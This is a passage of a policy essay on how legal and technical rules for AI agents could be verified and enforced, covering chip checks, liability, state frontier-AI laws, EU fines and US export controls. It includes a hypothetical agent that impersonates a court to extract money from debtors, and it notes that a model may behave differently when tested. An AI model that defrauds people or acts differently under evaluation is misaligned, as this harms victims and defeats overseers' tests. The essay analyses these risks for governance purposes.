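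Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and an auditor could easily see a change that large. But 6% would be far too much for a flat ban, because at a company with 500,000 H100s it amounts to 30,000 chips, which at full speed could exceed the training ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in under ten hours.

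### Chips that enforce rules

Some proposals would build the checks into the chips. The simplest is a location check, which could show whether chips have been smuggled to a country that isn't allowed to buy them. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied its key. In 2025 Nvidia built location-check software that its customers could choose to install.

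More ambitious designs would let the chip block work. A chip might need a new digital licence every few weeks, or chips might run at full speed only in small groups, which would prevent large training runs. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case that reacts to tampering. The second processor would check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. This could in principle enforce a treaty without showing either side the other's data. It is still only a design, and chips already in use would lack it.

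Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. A chip designed to stop working when a treaty body withdraws its licence does have a kill switch, and a state would want to be very sure that only the treaty body could use it.

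| Method | What it can show | Main thing it can't show | Stage in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | Which software a chip loaded | Whether the owner has attacked the hardware | On sale |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an answer came from a committed model | Whether the model is lawful | Working prototype, very costly |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody altered the recorded actions | Actions that bypassed the log | Technique in wide use, agent versions are prototypes |
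| Current sensor | Whether a chip is training or answering prompts | Which model is running or what it answers | Laboratory experiment |
| Audited computing accounts | How a company divides its chips' time | Work on chips it hasn't declared | Proposal |
| Location check | The greatest distance a chip can be from a server | What the chip is doing | Built, optional |
| Chip that enforces rules | That work stays within a coded limit | Work on older chips | Mostly on paper |

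In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the technical verification tools and judges that they aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming they stayed off. With better tools, the data centres could restart for permitted work.

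### Counting missiles and counting models

Arms control treaties have allowed enemies to verify each other's compliance without full transparency. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the objects on top of a missile while covers hid their design. A zero-knowledge proof does roughly the same for an AI model, confirming a fact about it without revealing its secrets. Under an earlier treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched.

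AI models don't suit this approach. A missile is large and takes months to build, whereas even a very large model can fit on a portable drive and be copied in hours. Inspectors can watch a state delete a model but can't know whether another copy exists. They also can't judge a model by its appearance, because the same parameters may be used to answer tax questions or to break into a power company's network. Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones and data centres need a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records and check how the machines are wired together. Counting chips can help limit how much AI a state trains or runs, but it doesn't show whether the state's AI agents obey a rule.

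Every method in the table can miss machines that an operator does not disclose, because attestation, proofs and logs cover only the machines that the operator connects to them. Lifland similarly argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors. Nuclear inspections had the same gap before the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret programme to enrich uranium elsewhere. Afterwards, many states accepted inspections that could reach undeclared sites.

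As with the power-grid treaty, the gap is smallest for large data centres and largest for a single agent on a few rented servers. Someone still has to rent those servers and give the agent its orders, so an informant may notice activity that sensors can't detect.

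## How can the law enforce a constraint?

Even when a regulator can show that an AI system broke a rule, the system has no money to lose and can't go to prison, so the law has to act on the people who build, sell and use it, or stop them from using it. Governments do this in different ways. American states make large developers publish safety plans and can fine them a few million dollars. The EU can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover. In June 2026 the US government sent a developer a letter that forced it to withdraw two models.

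### Who can be bound

O'Keefe and colleagues draft a sample duty for each of the four activities that a statute could regulate:

- Anyone who develops an AI agent must take reasonable care to ensure that it follows the law.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that doesn't follow the law, apart from some listed exceptions.
- Anyone who deploys an agent that doesn't follow the law is strictly liable.
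- Anyone who knowingly uses an agent that doesn't follow the law is liable.

A hypothetical American debt collection firm with twelve employees rents an AI agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on a model from a large developer. The firm tells the agent to recover more money. The agent emails 3,000 people, pretending to be a court, and each pays $400 they don't owe.

Under the sample duties, the firm could escape liability if it didn't know what kind of agent it had. The vendor would be liable even if it had been careful, while the developer would be liable only if it had been careless. The ban on possession would matter if the firm had downloaded an open-weight model, but officials would have to search private computers to enforce it.

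The duty the law imposes also determines who has a reason to prevent the next fraud. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, the vendor can check outgoing emails, and the firm will hear the complaints first. If the duty covers only people who knowingly use a lawless agent, the firm's owner has a good reason not to ask how the agent gets its results.

All four duties depend on whether the agent is law-following by design, not on whether it broke the law this time. O'Keefe and colleagues chose this approach because they expect even well-designed agents to break the law occasionally. It is fairer to a careful vendor, but the debtors would have to prove something about the agent's design, which is much harder than proving that the emails were fake because there is no accepted test for it.

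### Suing after the harm

In an ordinary negligence case, the debtors would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could treat the use of an AI henchman as careless in itself, so the debtors would only have to prove that it caused their loss. But American negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss, and these debtors lost only money. O'Keefe and colleagues would consider extending negligence to such losses when an agent acts criminally.

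Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for injury, property damage and some data loss caused by defective software, but not for purely financial loss.

Another option is to treat the agent like an employee. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The collection firm would therefore have to pay, because the agent sent the emails to do the job the firm gave it. Some scholars at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI thought that a rule like this could give private companies adequate incentives. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues also raises a question of fairness, since an agent may use criminal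 means to carry out an innocent instruction. One proposal would take both incentives and fairness into account by holding the developer to a lower standard of care the more reasonably the agent behaved.

The workshop's participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional tests for imposing fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Here, though, such duties would mainly protect the agent's client, the collection firm.

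A legislature can also let the state impose a civil penalty when an agent breaks the law, even if nobody suffers harm. This helps when each victim loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Why lawsuits may not be enough

Lawsuits deter a breach only if somebody discovers it. If one debtor in twenty discovers the fraud and sues successfully, the firm repays $60,000 of the $1.2 million it took. To make the fraud unprofitable, courts would have to award each of those 150 people $8,000. In general, the award has to equal the loss divided by the chance of a successful claim. Punitive damages could make up the difference, and O'Keefe and colleagues think they might be appropriate for a reckless developer. But the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss are constitutional, though it allowed for larger awards when the wrong is hard to detect.

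Proving the cause can also be difficult, because the developer can blame the vendor's instructions and the vendor can blame the model. If the firm has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, however large the award. A company could even put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

Insurance would help the victims, because an insurer can pay when the firm can't. It is much less clear whether it would make agents safer. According to the workshop report, insurers have to either price the risk accurately or help their customers reduce it. Otherwise a careless vendor pays about the same premium as a careful one. Insurers faced a similar task in cybersecurity and don't seem to have improved their customers' security much. AI agents could be harder to insure, since past claims are a poor guide to a product whose model may change every few months. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie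 Arnold argue in the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025) that insurance complements clear liability rules but can't replace them.

Lawsuits are weakest against governments because governments have legal immunities. Scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well liability would work for companies, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

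### Plans, audits and fines in three states

The strictest ex ante rules require approval before anyone may deploy a system, while lighter ones require disclosure or an audit. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the lighter approach. They cover developers of "frontier" models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

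| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

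Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any such developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws refer to acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't explain how to apply the mental element of these crimes to software. It also counts such acts as a catastrophic risk only if the model has no meaningful human oversight and a single incident could either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fake court emails look like theft by false pretence, but the damage was about a thousandth of that threshold.

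The crime clause only helps define the risks that a developer's safety framework must address. From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must write and publish a framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. Because the developer largely writes the rule that the state enforces, it has some reason to promise little.

Annual audits could make those promises more reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires them. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. This improves on METR's review of Anthropic, which Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing.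 But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

The fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can be fined at most 0.2% of that for a first violation, and only the state attorney general can seek the fine. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws, while California lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

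O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a disclosure that would be more useful for law-following AI. The law could require developers to publish which laws they instruct their agents to follow, along with the results of any tests of how reliably the agents follow them. A vendor choosing a model for debt collection could then look up how well it complied with consumer law in those tests.

### Fines and supervision in the EU

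The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. Breaking any of its prohibitions, including the nudification ban, can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. For most other duties, including the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and for misleading a regulator it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

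National authorities enforce most of the act, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One regulator can now examine both the model and a chatbot built on it, which makes it harder for a developer to blame one for a fault in the other. Regulators cannot fine companies for breaking the duties on high-risk systems until those duties, which have been postponed, apply.

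These are maximum fines, and a regulator has to find and prove a breach before it can impose one. A missing label will be easier to find and prove than manipulation that causes "significant" harm.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new AI law because it already enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does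 not establish that a company broke the law.

Deception would probably be easier to prove. If a company tells customers that its agent obeys the law and its own tests show otherwise, investigators can compare the two. This gives companies a reason to promise less. An unfairness case doesn't depend on promises, but the FTC has to show that the injury is substantial, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The fake court emails would easily meet this test, but a model that sometimes gives bad legal advice might not. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that a December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the ban applies to AI models.

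The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first breach of the general ban. Instead, it normally seeks an order and can fine the company for breaking it. An order can also control what a company does with its technology. In 2021 the FTC made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had developed with customers' photos, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. A similar order could set specific rules for how one company's AI agents behave, without a new law from Congress.

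### A voluntary framework and a letter

No federal statute requires approval for a new AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a "voluntary framework" for testing the most capable ones. It provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government review period before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

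Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to them, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, until the department withdrew the controls on 30 June.

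The government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safeguards. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

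The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to control sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

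The letter's legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions. One covers military intelligence uses in a few named countries, yet the letter restricted foreigners from everywhere. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Claude gets an answer but doesn't see the model's parameters. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

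The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Even so, the letter changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics,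 reaches much the same conclusion. The government reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

A separate article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme with no basis in statute. This protects companies less than it seems to, because a company that agrees to a government request has no order to challenge in court.

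The letter enforced the constraint extremely fast, since no lawsuit or audit could have taken a model away from every user in one evening. But Anthropic had not broken any published rule about how its models must behave, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how to comply. The method also works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't work on models whose parameters are already public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

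### Should new systems need approval?

A formal approval regime would replace private requests with a public test that a system must pass before release. The most common objection is that this would slow innovation and protect big companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than a start-up, and that companies would make their products more alike to pass. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023.

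A legislature can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as the states do with their heaviest duties. A threshold based on computing power protects them less over time, as more models cross it. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Approval would still cause some delay, and it is hard to know how much good a product would have done during that time.

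The other main objection is that approval gives the state too much power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. It points to China, where a registration process became a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party.

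Supporters of approval can reply that the events of June happened without an approval law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release, but accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. These limits would make abuse harder but not impossible, and a hostile president would inherit a permanent power over every new model.

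Approval is also unreliable if the test behind it is flawed. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and a company might then use its certificate as a defence in court. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits against its maker. Congress would have to state clearly that approval of an AI agent doesn't block such lawsuits.

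The case for approval is strongest for government AI agents, because the worry about state control is much weaker when the state is the customer. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with these agents. For private systems, disclosure and liability seem a better starting point, along with a narrow emergency power to suspend a dangerous model and quick access to a court.

### Cancelled contracts, certificates and purchasing

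The law can also remove the benefit of a breach. A person can usually cancel a contract they signed because of fraud, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar right for anyone whom an AI henchman induces to accept a bad deal. People who signed repayment plans because the collection agent's emails frightened them could then cancel the plans without waiting for a regulator. Courts could likewise set aside a government directive that came from a lawless agent. This works well for contracts and directives, but a court can't undo a police raid or erase what an insurer has learned from a patient's records.

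Another approach is to refuse to deal with uncertified agents. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that government agents transact only with agents whose digital identity shows they passed a law-following test. Banks could do the same, so the collection agent couldn't take payments without a certificate. If every important institution adopted this rule, though, the body that issued the certificates would have as much power as a licensing agency.

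Governments can also put behavioural constraints in their purchasing contracts, as US agencies already do for political neutrality. These constraints have some force because, under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly lies to the federal government about compliance in order to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. But a contract doesn't restrain an agency that wants its AI agent to break the law, since the agency can choose not to enforce that term.

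Chips could in principle block uncertified agents from running. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware helps Apple control which apps people can install. Congress could require federal agencies to use only such chips, which would make it harder for an official to switch quietly to a more obedient agent.

| Tool | What it can prevent | Whom it reaches | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
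| Negligence and strict liability | Harm that victims can notice and prove | Companies with money or insurance | Hidden breaches, insolvent firms, immune governments |
| Civil penalties | Breaches that a regulator can prove, even without a victim | Companies that the statute covers | Low fines, too few investigators |
| Disclosure and audits | False or secret safety practices | Mostly large developers | Developers that keep to a weak plan |
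| Approval before deployment | Use of systems that fail a test | Developers and deployers | Poor tests, political misuse |
| Export controls | Foreign access to a model | Developers that control access to their models | Models whose parameters are already public |
| Cancelling contracts and orders | Gains from unlawful deals and decisions | Whoever relies on the deal or decision | Harm that nobody can undo |
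| Refusing uncertified agents | Deals with untested agents | Agents that need someone else's cooperation | Crimes that need no cooperation |
| Purchasing conditions | Sales of unsuitable agents to agencies | Government vendors | Agencies that don't want to enforce them |
| Chip restrictions | Running uncertified agents | Owners of new chips | Older chips, immature technology |

### Enforcing the rules against the government

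Most of these tools rely on the government to act, which is a problem when the government itself breaks the law. The state laws on frontier models don't solve this. Illinois defines a developer as a private person or organisation, so a federal agency that trained its own model would have no duties under the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three states also exclude risks from lawful federal activity. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful activity, but the Constitution sharply limits what a state can do about a federal agency's conduct.

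Courts can order an agency to stop using an AI agent, but someone has to sue, and people under secret surveillance don't know that they have a case. The government can also end a dispute before it loses by withdrawing the action being challenged. Legion Legaltech challenged the export controls on Anthropic's models on 23 June, and the department withdrew them a week later. That may leave the judge with nothing to decide and the government free to rely on the same legal theory again.

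Congress can cut funding, hold hearings and set conditions in advance. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model only temporarily, with disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. The override would need careful drafting, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expired after 30 days unless Congress renewed it would avoid this problem.

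Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, could read an AI agent's logs and the orders it received. But the president can remove them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

An agent that refuses an illegal order acts before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't need a plaintiff, a majority in Congress or an inspector who hasn't been dismissed. But its refusal can't be the only safeguard, because the agency can change the agent's instructions or replace it with one that obeys. A statute could make that harder by requiring that an outside body certify each replacement and that Congress receive a record of every refused order. An official could still replace an agent that had refused to search his critics' tax returns, but he would have to explain the replacement.
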